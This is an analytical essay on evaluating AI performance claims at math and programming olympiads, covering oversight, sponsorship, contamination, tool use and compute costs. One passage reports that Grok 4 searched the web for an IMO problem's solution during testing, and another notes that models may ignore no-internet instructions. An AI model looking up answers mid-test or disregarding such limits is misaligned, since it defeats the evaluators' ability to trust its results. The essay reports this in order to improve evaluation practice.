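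Outsiders can check Google's claim that it would have come second, because the ICPC's ranking rules are public. Google gave a combined time of 677 minutes for its ten problems. The University of Tokyo, which came second, also solved ten, with a total of 1,116 minutes. Google's post did not make clear whether its figure included penalties for rejected programs. A commenter on Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, reported that Gemini had used 17 submissions for the ten problems. That would be seven rejections, or 140 penalty minutes. Gemini also started ten minutes after the students, so measuring from their start would add up to ten minutes for each problem, or 100 in all. The least favourable total is

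677 + 140 + 100 = 917 minutes,

which is still well ahead of Tokyo. Google's placing therefore holds up as a matter of scoring. It can't tell us how much computing or human help went into the ten programs.

The ICPC's account of OpenAI's entry was more enthusiastic and less clear. Commenters in the Codeforces discussion that jonathanirvings opened quoted the ICPC's page as saying OpenAI solved the problems "under ICPC oversight". OpenAI used a "special AI test environment" added to the contest's local judge, and its team was "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment".

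One commenter wondered what the oversight had involved. Another suspected that OpenAI had obtained better conditions than Google to outshine it. The quoted phrases don't settle the matter. A less restrictive environment could mean more computing power, or that the ICPC did not apply its usual penalties for late or rejected programs. A difference only in penalties wouldn't affect the comparison with the best human team, because 12 solved problems beat 11 whatever the times. The comparison would be much less direct if the restrictions concerned machines or access to the judge.

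The phrase "local judge" is also easy to misread. It means that the ICPC tested the programs in Baku, but OpenAI's models could have been running elsewhere when they wrote them, such as in a data centre on another continent.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI said that its system received the problems as the standard PDF and had five hours to submit solutions, and that the company made no special adjustments for the contest. This is consistent with the ICPC's mention of a special test environment, since organisers can build a separate route to the judge for an unchanged model. OpenAI researcher Ahmed El-Kishky later told Willison that the system had no internet access, but outsiders had only the company's word for this, with no finding from the ICPC.

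The judge's acceptance of the programs is therefore solid evidence in both cases. The ICPC was explicit about its limits in Google's case. The word "oversight" suggests something more in OpenAI's case, but without a description of who watched what, it isn't enough to treat the run as a supervised entry.

### AtCoder's exhibition matches

AtCoder ran its 2025 heuristic final as a public "Humans vs AI" exhibition, with twelve human finalists on site and OpenAI's system competing under the account name OpenAIAHC. The system came second to the programmer known as Psyho. *OpenAI's Internal Model Almost Wins World Coding Competition* (wes-roth, 2025) lists the account name, the result and the use of AtCoder's standard sandbox as the only confirmed facts about the entry.

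A *sandbox* is a closed environment in which a judge runs submitted programs safely and under the same time and memory limits. Those limits don't apply to the system that writes the programs. OpenAI could have used one machine or thousands to generate and test candidates, and the program that reached AtCoder would have run under the same limits. Readers therefore can't infer how much computing power an AI used from the fact that its code ran in the standard sandbox.

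In 2026 OpenAI won both divisions. AtCoder's published page for the algorithm final set no limit on the AI's hardware. OpenAI's 4,000-point lead over the best human is beyond dispute, but the published rules don't establish how many machines it used.

Unlike the other contests, the exhibitions largely avoid the selective reporting of their own results that makes a single success hard to interpret. AtCoder's page announced the 2026 match in advance and named OpenAI, so everyone would have known if the company had lost or failed to turn up. The IOI organisers kept the entrants' names private, so a company with a poor score could say nothing. Even a public match doesn't reveal how many private trials the company ran before it agreed to take part.

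A live match also sets a time limit. The AI's programs went to the same judge as the humans' during the same contest, so the company could not have worked on the problems for another day. For these reasons, the AtCoder results are better evidence than a score a company reports days later, even though outsiders know little about the equipment used for either.

### When the entrant is also a sponsor

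OpenAI officially sponsored the 2025 AtCoder finals and the 2025 IOI. In his report to the IOI's General Assembly, Tan thanked OpenAI as one of three new sponsors that came forward after the olympiad lost a major one. The conference programme on the IOI (2025) host's website lists a half-hour sponsor talk by two OpenAI employees. One of them was Alexander Wei, who had announced the company's IMO result eleven days earlier.

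The treasurer, Eljakim Schrijvers, told the committee that AI companies were paying the IOI "substantial" amounts in connection with the AI contest, but that the exact figures were part of private sponsorship agreements. Mexico's delegates, and later Canada's, asked the Assembly how much the companies were paying, but neither got a figure. Fredrik Niemelä, a member of the committee, said only that he felt it was not enough.

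The IOI relies heavily on sponsors, so it has a strong reason to keep them happy. Its central budget for 2026 forecast an income of 27,500 euros. Central sponsorship came to roughly 300,000 euros, according to the IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings*. Two sponsors had recently withdrawn, and Tan had earlier told the committee that the 2025 olympiad might not have taken place without global sponsors.

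A sponsor would find it hard to buy a better score in these contests, because both the IOI and AtCoder used an automatic judge, which gives a program the same result whoever wrote it. The conflict of interest affects the decisions people make, such as whether a company may compete remotely, when it receives the tasks, how closely staff watch it and which restrictions to relax. Organisers may even approve the company's announcement. At the IOI, the organisation that received the companies' money was also to judge whether the wording of their announcements was acceptable.

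There is no evidence that the IOI favoured OpenAI. Its draft rules worked against a sponsor's commercial interests, since they delayed the news by a week and required remote companies to say that nobody had supervised them. The committee also did not want the companies to dominate the headlines. But the secrecy was as much of a problem as the sponsorship, because delegates and readers could not tell whether sponsorship had influenced the decision to hold the contest or the terms on which remote companies entered.

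Published prices avoid some of this. In 2026 the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a separate contest, let sponsors enter two models free and other organisations one, and charged 25,000 euros for each extra model. The rules in IOAI's *AI Model Track* still gave sponsors an advantage, because two free entries mean two chances of a good result. Companies could also nominate a representative to the AI track's jury, subject to the organisers' approval. But anyone can read these terms and take them into account.

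When an entrant has paid the organiser, it helps to know whether non-sponsors could have entered on the same terms, and whether someone without a stake in the sponsorship set the conditions. According to the IOI's February minutes, the organisers might charge AI contestants for the extra costs. A published fee for staff and equipment would be cleaner than sponsorship, because a company gains less goodwill by paying it than by funding the olympiad.

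### What happened in 2026

Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on the 2026 IMO paper. These scores are plausible, since other models also got full marks on it, but neither company's announcement substitutes for a statement by the IMO.

Xiaohongshu claims that the IMO's organisers evaluated its answers. Full marks from the coordinators would mean that they found no gap in any of the six proofs, but they could award those marks without knowing how the system produced the proofs. Unless the IMO says that it observed the run, its marking is evidence only for the score.

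The IOI spent the months before its 2026 olympiad deciding whether to hold another AI contest. When the IOI committee met in Tashkent in February, Tan said the intention was to hold one that August, more formally than in 2025. The secretary, J.P. Pretti, pointed out that the committee had not agreed to this. The scientific committee had already asked for clear requirements. The committee was cautious but open to the idea, and set up a working group that aimed to have a plan by June.

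It is unclear whether the contest then went ahead. The human olympiad took place from 9 to 15 August with nearly 400 contestants, and China's Xu Qiwen won with 498.27 points out of 600, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). After OpenAI's victories at AtCoder, The Decoder had named the IOI as OpenAI's likely next target, but this was a journalist's expectation and does not show that OpenAI entered. NVIDIA's run on the 2026 tasks was its own, so it does not show that the IOI hosted an AI track. It is also unclear whether the ICPC had an AI track at its 2026 World Finals, or on what terms.

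A reader who sees a score from any of these contests should look for a page from the organisers that names the track and sets out its rules. A company can truthfully say that it scored more than Xu on the IOI tasks even if it downloaded them and attempted them on its own. The same score from an entry in an official on-site track would be much stronger evidence.

### Ranking the arrangements

The table ranks these arrangements by how much an outsider can conclude without trusting the developer. A live judge ranks above expert marking after the event because it also establishes when the answers arrived.

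| Rank | Arrangement | Cases | What an outsider may infer | What still rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contest staff watch the system run | The on-site company at the 2025 IOI | The system worked within the contest's limits, without internet access or meaningful human help | Preparation before the contest and the number of attempts |
| 2 | The contest's judge scores a public match | OpenAI at AtCoder, 2025 and 2026 | The score and timing are genuine, and the company could not have hidden a failure | Human help, computing power and the number of attempts |
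| 3 | The contest's judge scores an entry, but outsiders don't know of any close supervision | OpenAI and Google at the 2025 ICPC finals; OpenAI at the 2025 IOI | The programs passed the official tests during the contest | The same, and whether other entrants kept poor scores private |
| 4 | The organisers' graders mark finished proofs | Google at the 2025 IMO | The proofs meet the contest's standard | Everything about how the system produced them, including the time it took |
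| 5 | The company chooses the graders and publishes the proofs | OpenAI at the 2025 IMO | The proofs are correct, if other mathematicians agree | The same, and the exact mark |
| 6 | The company announces a score, and no independent party confirms it | Huawei at the 2026 IMO, on the first reports | The company is willing to make the claim in public | The score itself and everything behind it |

Some entries can move up after the event. If Huawei published its six proofs, mathematicians could mark them and its entry would move up to the fifth row. If the IMO confirmed that its coordinators had awarded Xiaohongshu 42 points, that entry would move up to the fourth row, alongside Google's from the year before. Neither company can reach the first row by disclosing more later, because that row requires an observer to be present while the system is running.

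## Look for outside help, leaked problems and special preparation

Nobody outside the company watched most of these systems run, so readers have to rely on the company's own account of what help a system had. A system can get help from people, websites and software during a run, or from training, tips and an early look at the problems beforehand. A correct answer is still correct with help, but the help affects what else readers can conclude from the score.

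| Kind of help | What would reveal it | Claim it weakens | What survives besides the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone restates a problem or gives a hint | Everything the system received, compared with the official paper | It worked under the contestants' conditions | What the system can do with an expert beside it |
| Someone restarts failed runs | Start and stop times for every run, with reasons | It would do as well on a fresh paper | It can solve the problems if it gets enough tries |
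| Someone chooses between outputs | Every finished output and a record of who chose | It can tell its good answers from its bad ones | Its attempts include good answers |
| Internet access | A network log | It solved the problems itself | It can find a solution and write it up |
| Code and mathematical software | A list of the tools and a log of their use | It worked under the contestants' conditions | It can solve such problems for users with the same software |
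| Training, worked solutions and tips aimed at the contest | A description of the training and the full instructions | It is a general system | It may do as well on the next paper of the same kind |
| Early sight of the problems | Training dates and a list of who had access | Every claim about its ability | Nothing |

### Help from people during the run

Xiaohongshu was fairly clear about human help in its 2026 IMO entry, saying that the test "strictly prohibited" any human intervention, as The Standard reports. According to *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金，第三题解法让冠军选手直呼优雅* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 网易, the system read the problems in English and the staff only had to keep it running.

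Someone may have to restart a system to keep it running, and whether this counts as outside help depends on the reason. Restarting with the same input after a server failure adds nothing to the answer. But someone who reads a draft and restarts because it isn't leading to a solution has done part of the contestant's job. A sensible rule is that the decision to restart must not depend on what the system has written.

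Even restarts after a crash can favour the system. Hard problems lead to long runs, which are more likely to fill the memory or hit a fault. The system may therefore get extra tries on the problems where it most needs them.

Translating a problem into Lean can give away part of the solution. Many olympiad problems ask contestants to find a value and prove that it is right. A Lean version can either leave the value blank or supply it, in which case the system only has to prove it. Joseph Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, noted that all five non-geometry problems on the 2025 paper asked for such a value. He published his own Lean versions and argued that companies reporting results on formal statements should use a common version. Otherwise, he said, they would deserve criticism for making their results hard to compare. In 2024, AlphaProof had to find the values itself, although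 people translated the problems for it. But Oktai Tatanov pointed out in the same discussion that common tests of Lean systems often supply them.

Extra text in the instructions may be harmless. Jason Rute, another participant, was suspicious of tests that didn't tell the model the problems came from the IMO or were hard. Some IMO problems look easy, and he had realised that his own solution to the sixth problem must be wrong because it was too simple for an olympiad. Contestants know which exam they are sitting, so telling the model this puts it on equal terms. But suggesting induction for one problem, as two researchers did in an early test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, gives the model help that no contestant gets.

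### Software that contestants lack

IMO contestants work with pens, rulers and compasses. *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Xiaohongshu's system could write and run Python programs. It wrote candidate proofs in ordinary language, without using Lean, then looked for gaps and revised the proofs, sometimes over several rounds. The trade journalist 钟 (2026) reports in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* that Huawei's system could use software for symbolic algebra and geometric drawing. Willison wrote that Google's 2025 system, like OpenAI's, had no tools or internet access.

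Problem 3 on the 2026 paper gives an idea of how much such software could help. Two players cut a stick and take turns claiming the pieces, and the task is to find the share the first player can guarantee. Evan Chen (2026), in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, gives the answer as 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1), where *n* is the number of cuts each player may make. For one, two and three cuts, that is 2/3, 4/7 and 8/15. A program that worked out those three values would make the formula easy to guess.

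The system would still have to prove the formula for every *n*, which no number of examples can do. Examples are also not enough for Problem 6, which defines a sequence of whole numbers and requires a proof that the gaps between them repeat. A short program can print thousands of terms and display the pattern for any given start. But contestants already know from the question that the pattern exists, and the hard part is proving it for every possible start.

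Geometry software can also test intermediate guesses. Chen's solution to Problem 2 relies on seven points lying on one circle. A program can check such a guess to many decimal places almost instantly, while a student has to trust a hand-drawn figure.

Tools therefore weaken the comparison with students much more than they weaken the proofs. They also complicate comparisons between years. Xiaohongshu's system had Python and was tested on a different exam paper from Google's 2025 system, but 机器之心 presented its higher score as a sign of a year's progress. The problem of comparing AI with humans mostly goes away in programming contests, where human contestants can run their code too. For a mathematician deciding whether to use a system, access to Python is an advantage.

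### What the companies disclosed about preparation

Google DeepMind described its 2025 preparation in fairly specific terms. Luong and Lockhart (2025) wrote in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the company gave this version of Gemini extra training on problem-solving and theorem-proving data. The company also gave the model "access to a curated corpus of high-quality solutions" to mathematics problems and included general hints on approaching IMO problems in its instructions. The acknowledgements thank 50 experts for providing data and evaluations.

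Google's use of the word "access" doesn't make clear whether Gemini was only trained on the solutions or could also consult them during the exam. Training on them is much like how students prepare, but students are not allowed to consult solutions during the exam.

OpenAI presented its 2025 system as a general one. Noam Brown said it was not an IMO-specific model and did not retrieve documents during the test. His colleague Jerry Tworek said the team had done "very little IMO-specific work", which is a slightly weaker claim than saying it had done none. Brown also said the company's progress in reasoning had involved collecting and training on high-quality mathematical data.

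The two companies' preparation may therefore have been more alike than their announcements suggest. Both trained on selected mathematics, and neither published a list of what it used. Google said it used hints and worked solutions, while OpenAI gave only a broad description. It would be a mistake to mark Google down for giving more detail, because readers can work out how general hints might affect a score but have no way to judge the effect of "very little".

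Huawei's entry was the most openly specialised. 钟 describes it as an agent optimised for contests rather than a general model. The company says it is already trying out some of the technology in education and scientific computing.

Xiaohongshu's entry was also more specialised than its name suggests. Some reports credited the perfect score to dots3-note Preview, which the company released on 14 August 2026. *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (van Weelie, 2026) corrected this, explaining that the score came from a separately developed branch of the model, running inside a scaffold that the company had built for its own use. People who download the public model don't get the system that was used in the olympiad.

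None of this preparation was cheating. Students who reach the IMO have usually spent years studying past problems and worked solutions, with advice from coaches, and this doesn't diminish their medals. Such preparation weakens the claim that a system is general, but not the claim that it solved the six problems under the stated conditions. It may also make a good score on the next olympiad more likely.

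### How a system can meet a new problem before or during the test

Developers like new contest papers because old ones suffer from *contamination*, meaning that the system has seen a problem, its solution or a close variant before or during the test. 网易 quotes an unnamed AI researcher who said that models soon learn whatever appears online, so only unpublished material can test them. A model can't have learned a new paper's official solutions in training if the training ended before the exam and nobody leaked the problems. But the article overstates this when it claims that a new IMO paper means nobody can train a model for it in advance. The developer can still train the model on similar problems, and the system can still look up a solution during the run.

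Solutions appear quickly. The 2026 exams were on 15 and 16 July, according to Australian Maths Trust's *Australia’s brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai* (2026). A version of Chen's notes dated 17 July has full solutions, drawn partly from the organisers and partly from the online community. It also links to forum threads about the problems.

The companies received each day's problems only after the students had finished. This presumably protects the exam from leaks, but the systems started work just as the contestants became free to discuss the answers. A deadline of a few hours limits how many posted solutions a system could find, but only blocking its internet access can rule out a search.

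A model may search for the answer even if nobody tells it to, so a tester's statement that they didn't ask it to look anything up is a poor assurance. In July 2025 Ralph Furman hurried to test public models as soon as the IMO problems leaked, because he knew of no good way to stop a model with web search from looking up the solutions. In the discussion that Myers had opened, he reported that xAI's model Grok 4 searched for the problem statement and its solution when people used it through the app, and he posted a screenshot of the search. This doesn't prove that Grok found a usable proof, or that tests run outside the app had the same flaw.

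An unusual solution isn't much assurance that a system worked alone either. 网易 quoted former medallists from China's national olympiad who admired the elegance of Xiaohongshu's answer to Problem 3. According to 机器之心, contestants usually turn that problem into one about networks, whereas the system used induction. It divided the stick into pieces that shrink by a constant factor and proved a limit on how much the first player could lose. Chen's notes contain a short, similar induction proof. The resemblance doesn't suggest copying, since two good solvers can easily find the same argument, but it means that the proof's elegance can't rule out outside help. If the organisers' records put Xiaohongshu's answer before 17 July, as the reported deadline implies, they would at least rule out that version of the notes as its source.

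Some contest problems aren't entirely new. In February 2025 the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos was surprised by how well small models did on the new American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a US qualifying exam with whole-number answers. He searched the web and found matching or very similar questions for three of the problems. One of them asked for the number bases *b* in which 17 divides 97. This means that *b* + 7 must divide 9*b* + 7, and someone had already asked on Quora when that happens.

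The older question was worded differently but used the same arithmetic, so a model that had learned it would have had very little left to work out. Since 9*b* + 7 equals 9(*b* + 7) − 56, *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7 only if it also divides 56. The bases above 9 that work are 21 and 49, and the answer is their sum, 70.

Papailiopoulos's finding doesn't prove that the models had learned those pages, and a well-prepared student might have recognised the problem too. Near-copies also help less in a proof contest, where an answer alone earns little. Still, a few of them can change a score considerably. For example, a system with a 60% chance of solving each of six problems has a 23% chance of solving at least five. If near-copies raise its chance on two of the problems to 95%, that 23% rises to 44%.

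Early access to the problems is harder to detect because the evidence may be private. An IMO problem is written months before the exam, and its proposer, the people who draw up the shortlist and the Jury all see it in advance. AI companies also pay olympiad experts for data and advice. There is no public evidence that any company used such a connection to see the problems early, but it is reasonable to ask whether anyone who helped prepare a system also had access to them.

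AI systems that invent problems could create another way for an entrant to have seen a problem before the contest. Peking University's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026) describes TongGeometry, a system that generates and solves olympiad geometry problems. Three of its problems appeared in 2024 in a Chinese team-selection exam and a leading US olympiad. If the developer of such a system entered it in a contest that used one of its problems, the system would have already generated that problem, even though it was new to every student.

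### How to check for contamination

A reader first needs to know when the developer stopped training the model, when the system received the problems, when the first solutions appeared online and when the organisers received the answers. An answer that arrived before any public solution can't have been copied from one. Announcement dates can't replace these dates. For example, news of Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's scores came out on 21 and 22 July, several days after Chen's notes, so it doesn't show that the systems finished before solutions were available.

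The next thing to ask for is a network log, preferably from the equipment that carries the connection rather than from the model's own account. The log should cover anywhere the system runs code, because a Python program can download a web page. 机器之心 describes how Xiaohongshu's system used Python but does not mention whether that environment had an internet connection. If it had none, the company could remove much of the doubt by saying so and providing the log.

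Outsiders who repeat the test need the same protection. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, describes in *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* (2026) how it tested several models on the 2026 IMO problems. It told the models not to use the internet, gave them only a tool for submitting solutions, and afterwards checked the records of their work for browsing. Withholding a browser is a stronger safeguard than the instruction, which a model might ignore. The Standard's report of Deedy Das's test doesn't mention whether his four models could search the internet.

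Cline also argued that the problems were too new to be in the models' training data. That was reasonable for models whose training had ended before the exam, but the argument gets weaker with every new release. The training data for a model trained in the autumn of 2026 may well include Chen's notes.

Anyone can search for earlier versions of a problem, but searching for the official wording isn't enough. In the AIME case, a search for "17 divides 97" could easily miss a question about *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. It is better to write the problem in several forms and look through forums, past papers and national contests in other languages. If a close match turns up, the simplest remedy is to report the score with and without that problem. For example, a system that solved all six problems, one of which had a close match, still solved five that appear to be new.

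The most direct test is to compare the system's score on the public paper with its score on unreleased problems of similar difficulty. A much lower score on the private set would suggest that the system had seen something that helped it on the public paper. The test needs far more than six problems in each set. If a system solved five of six public problems and two of six private ones, a gap at least that large in favour of the public set would occur by chance about 12% of the time, even if the sets were equally hard for it. If it solved 25 of 30 public problems and 10 of 30 private ones, that chance would be below one in a thousand.

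Unused problems from the IMO shortlist are an obvious source of unseen test problems, because the IMO keeps the list confidential until the following year's olympiad. But national teams use some of them for training and selection before then, so they may leak. Testers also have to be careful about where they run the system, since a problem sent to a company's servers is no longer entirely private and may not be safe to reuse.

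## Account for time and computing

A system can work offline, without help, on problems that nobody leaked, and still have far more resources than any student. Announcements usually mention that the system kept to the contest's time limit, but that doesn't limit how many machines it used.

### What a time limit leaves out

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of its system side by side through one 4.5-hour IMO paper. The work comes to

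1,000 × 4.5 = 4,500 machine-hours.

One machine would need more than six months to do the computing in this run. If each copy of the model occupies eight chips, as a large model easily can, the run uses 36,000 chip-hours. The company could truthfully describe both this run and a run with a single copy as "within the time limit."

The chip maker NVIDIA entered the 2026 IMO with a system of roughly this size. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that it scored 30 points, one more than gold required, and that official IMO graders marked its proofs. The system used about 4,785 GPU-hours over the two sessions. A *GPU-hour* is one hour's work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, so the system used an average of about 530 processors for nine hours. It generated 2.31 billion *tokens*, the fragments of text that language models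 read and write.

The system's use of computing was very uneven across the problems. It found its proof of Problem 1 after 11.7 GPU-hours. It used more than half of the total GPU-hours on Problems 3 and 6 and earned one point on each.

Converting these figures into student-hours can't settle whether the contest was fair, because the result depends on the unit. NVIDIA's entry used as many hours of processor time as about 530 students would spend sitting both papers. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 0.18 kilowatt-hours over nine hours, so if each processor draws about a kilowatt, the entry used some 27,000 times as much energy as one student's brain. Neither ratio is the correct one, since the IMO's time limit puts students on equal terms only because each has one brain. These measures are more useful for comparing two AI systems, or for estimating what it would cost to repeat a result.

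The time limit still matters because some work has to happen in order. NVIDIA's system revised its proofs in rounds, each using criticism of earlier drafts. It had settled on all six submissions within 100 minutes and found no improvements in the remaining time. NVIDIA then let it run past the deadline, and after 8 hours and 25 minutes of searching, it found a better answer to Problem 6. Independent mathematicians unofficially gave that answer 4 points out of 7. By that estimate, the system would have scored three more points without the deadline. More processors might have shortened each round, but each revision would still have had to wait for an earlier draft.

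### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 at the 2024 IMO

Google DeepMind disclosed that its 2024 entry went well past the students' time limit. The entry combined two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, using a language model and the learning method behind AlphaZero, the company's program for chess and Go. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, using a language model paired with a program that makes logical deductions from a diagram.

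Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 within 19 seconds, once people had translated the problem into formal language. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including Problem 6, which only five of the 609 contestants had solved. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, so the entry scored 28 points.

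The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. Three days is 16 times the length of a session in which students had to attempt three problems.

The company published AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in November 2025, adding some detail about what had happened. The 2024 announcement had credited AlphaProof with generating candidate answers and proving or disproving them. According to a passage Oliver Tacmon quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), the candidates came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a public model, which had Python and some worked examples. Gemini produced hundreds of candidates, including the correct answers.

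Much of the computing went into *test-time reinforcement learning*, in which the system trains itself further on the problem in front of it. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains the process, which runs roughly like this:

1. The system writes a large set of variants of the problem. A variant might be a special case, for example.
2. It tries to prove the variants and the original, and Lean checks every proof.
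3. It uses the successful proofs to adjust the language model, which gets better at this family of problems.
4. It tries again with the improved model, and repeats the cycle until it proves the original.

A stuck student might also invent easier questions for practice, but not for three days with an error-free marker. This practice slightly changed the model while it worked on a problem, which blurs the line between training and test-time compute. A company that counted only the computing used to write answers would therefore leave out a large part of the work. *Aristotle* (2025), which describes Harmonic's system for the 2025 IMO, reports that the system also retrained itself on records of its own attempts when a problem remained unsolved.

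Google's announcement gave the number of days but not the number of chips. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) lists the figures Google later reported for AlphaProof. Test-time training used 500 TPU-days per benchmark problem (a TPU is Google's own AI chip). For a benchmark of 244 problems, that comes to 122,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 used for AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning.

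About 167 chips could do 500 TPU-days of work in three days, and about 2,700 could do it in 4.5 hours if the work divided up perfectly. These figures are not for the olympiad run, but they show why "three days" is a poor measure of the computing used. A company with enough chips might bring a similar effort much closer to the students' time limit without making its system more efficient.

AlphaProof's long running time is no reason to doubt its proofs, because Lean checked them. But the long running time does mean that AlphaProof's result is comparable to a silver medallist's in points and little else.

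### The Deep Think that won gold and the one on sale

Google DeepMind kept to the time limit in 2025. Luong and Lockhart wrote that Gemini Deep Think scored its 35 points using "parallel thinking", which lets the model explore several possible solutions at once and combine them. They did not say how many chips or tokens the model used.

Eleven days later the company released a version of Deep Think to the public, which Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* calls a "variation" of the gold-medal model. The original spent hours on complex problems. The public version was faster but reached only bronze level on the same IMO paper in internal tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) gives its score as 60.7%, or about 25.5 points out of 42. The gold-medal version scored 83.3%.

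Willison (2025) noted in *Deep Think in the Gemini app* that even the bronze-level version was only for subscribers paying $250 a month, who got a fixed number of prompts a day. Google gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians and academics.

The drop of nearly ten points is approximate, since IMO coordinators marked the original and Google did its own assessment of the release. Less computing may not explain the whole drop, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. But the model card describes the same kinds of extra training and the same collection of worked solutions as the gold announcement, and Google stressed the difference in speed, so shorter thinking probably explains much of the gap.

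Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* gives a better idea of what subscribers were getting. Google paid for the study, but Epoch AI kept editorial control. Epoch AI gave the public version two of the harder 2024 IMO problems, ten times each, and the model never solved either. One was Problem 6, which AlphaProof had solved. Both problems were public before the model's knowledge cut-off, which should have made them easier, if anything.

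Epoch AI did not test the gold-medal version, so these failures are evidence only about the public one. They are still a good reason to ask which version an announcement describes. In December 2025 Google released a successor, Gemini 3 Deep Think. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, described it as building on the variants that had reached gold standard. This is a weaker claim than saying Google had released those variants, and only a new test can show whether users got the same ability.

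### Sakana AI's bill and OpenAI's missing figures

Sakana AI was much more open about its win over 804 people in an AtCoder heuristic contest in December 2025. The four-hour run cost about $1,300. Around $1,000 went on fees for other companies' models, and the rest on infrastructure such as cloud servers. According to Sakana AI, its agent called OpenAI's GPT-5.2 2,654 times and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview 2,119 times, both with reasoning set to high. That is about 20 calls a minute. The company also published logs of the run.

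A business with a scheduling problem can use these figures to compare $325 an hour with the cost of hiring a specialist, or to work out the bill if model prices halved. The figures also help to explain the win. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the contest problem, thought that people still showed better judgement in part of the task, but that no human could match the agent's volume of trial and error.

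However, the $1,300 covers only one contest and excludes the cost of development and earlier entries. Sakana AI acknowledged that this was the agent's first win and that its overall rating corresponded to 66th place among active competitors. Someone who spent the same amount on another contest should not expect to come first.

OpenAI gave no compute figure for its 2025 entries. Its IMO team discussed compute in general terms in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Noam Brown said the team had scaled up parallel computing, with several agents working together, but probably couldn't go into much detail about the techniques. Sheryl Hsu said they "threw a lot of compute at problem six", and the model replied that it had no answer. Brown also wrote, in a post that Willison reproduced, that the model thought for hours, compared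 with seconds for the company's earlier o1 model, and that it was more efficient with its thinking.

A buyer can't work out a price from these remarks, because "hours" could describe one copy of the model or ten thousand, and "more efficient" is meaningless without a baseline.

The difference in disclosure is only partly a matter of candour. Sakana AI rented models at published prices, so it had a bill it could publish without giving away many secrets. A company that runs its own unreleased model might reveal something about the model's size or future price by publishing its costs. That is an understandable reason to withhold the figure, but it still leaves readers without that information.

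### How much the missing figure matters

One view is that a score with no compute figure is almost no evidence of practical ability. In Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), the computer scientist Ramón López de Mántaras called AlphaProof's result excellent but raised a related concern, that such heavy computing would make it hard for others to reproduce the work or use the system. This objection applies to the claim that other people can use the system. If solving a problem costs $100,000, a mathematician with an ordinary research budget can't afford to use it, however good the proof is.

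The gap between the two versions of Deep Think strongly supports this view. A subscriber who took the gold medal as a guide would have expected nearly ten points more than the product delivered. Such a score is of some use to a buyer, but not much, because it proves only that somebody can get the result with enough time and computing.

Forecasters can reasonably care less about time and computing, because they want to know what AI in general will be able to do in a few years, not whether one announced system is ready to use. Costs in this field fall quickly, so on this view the first success matters more than its price. When OpenAI announced its IMO result, Brown wrote that there was still a lot of room to improve efficiency.

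Events have since mostly favoured the forecasters. Within a year of the experimental systems' gold medals, an outsider got four different models to score full marks on a new IMO paper. *Eureka* (2026) reports formal proofs of 22 out of 24 olympiad problems at about $1.18 per solved problem. AlphaProof's 500 TPU-days per benchmark problem would cost $12,000 even at a dollar per chip-hour. The problems were different, so the ratio between these sums is very rough, but the problems would have to differ enormously in difficulty to explain a gap that large.

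Even so, falling costs don't make the starting cost irrelevant. Suppose that the price of a given result falls tenfold every year, and that the result becomes widely useful at $10. If it costs *C* dollars today, the wait in years is

log₁₀(*C* / 10).

If costs fall tenfold a year, a result that costs $1,000 today would take two years to reach $10, and one that costs $1 million would take five. A forecaster who doesn't know which cost is closer to the truth can confidently predict that the ability will become cheap, but may be wrong by three years about when.

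Without the compute figure, readers also can't tell why the score improved. A company can raise its score by building a better model or by spending 100 times as much on the old one. Better models may keep coming, but few companies can multiply their spending by 100 every year. A forecaster who mistakes one kind of progress for the other will extend the wrong trend. Compute figures therefore matter much more for predicting when people will be able to afford to use AI for a task than for predicting whether AI will be able to do it.

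### Figures worth asking for

A total in dollars is the easiest figure to understand, but prices change, so the token counts behind it are worth keeping too. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tests models on 68 mathematical conjectures, allowed each attempt $300 and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the testers tracked spending with an older model's prices. They later recalculated from the token counts, which they could not have done from a dollar total alone, and found that the true costs were 1.8 to 2.0 times as high. The model had disproved one conjecture at a true cost of $405, so they removed that result from the main score.

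A figure in GPU-hours needs the name of the chip, because rental prices differ. *Beyond the Library* (2026) prices the computing behind several proof systems, using $3.00 an hour for one system's processors and $0.70 for another's. At $3.00 an hour, the computing for NVIDIA's IMO entry would have cost about $14,400. The entry used newer chips that may rent for more, and at $6.00 an hour the total would be about $28,700.

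The count should also include work that produced no solution. On *Eureka*'s olympiad problems, total spending was $1.18 per solved problem, 5.3 times the average cost of a successful run, which was about 22 cents. Moshkov and colleagues report that NVIDIA's entry had used 1,464 GPU-hours on the six problems by the time it found the proofs it submitted, and 4,785 by the time it stopped.

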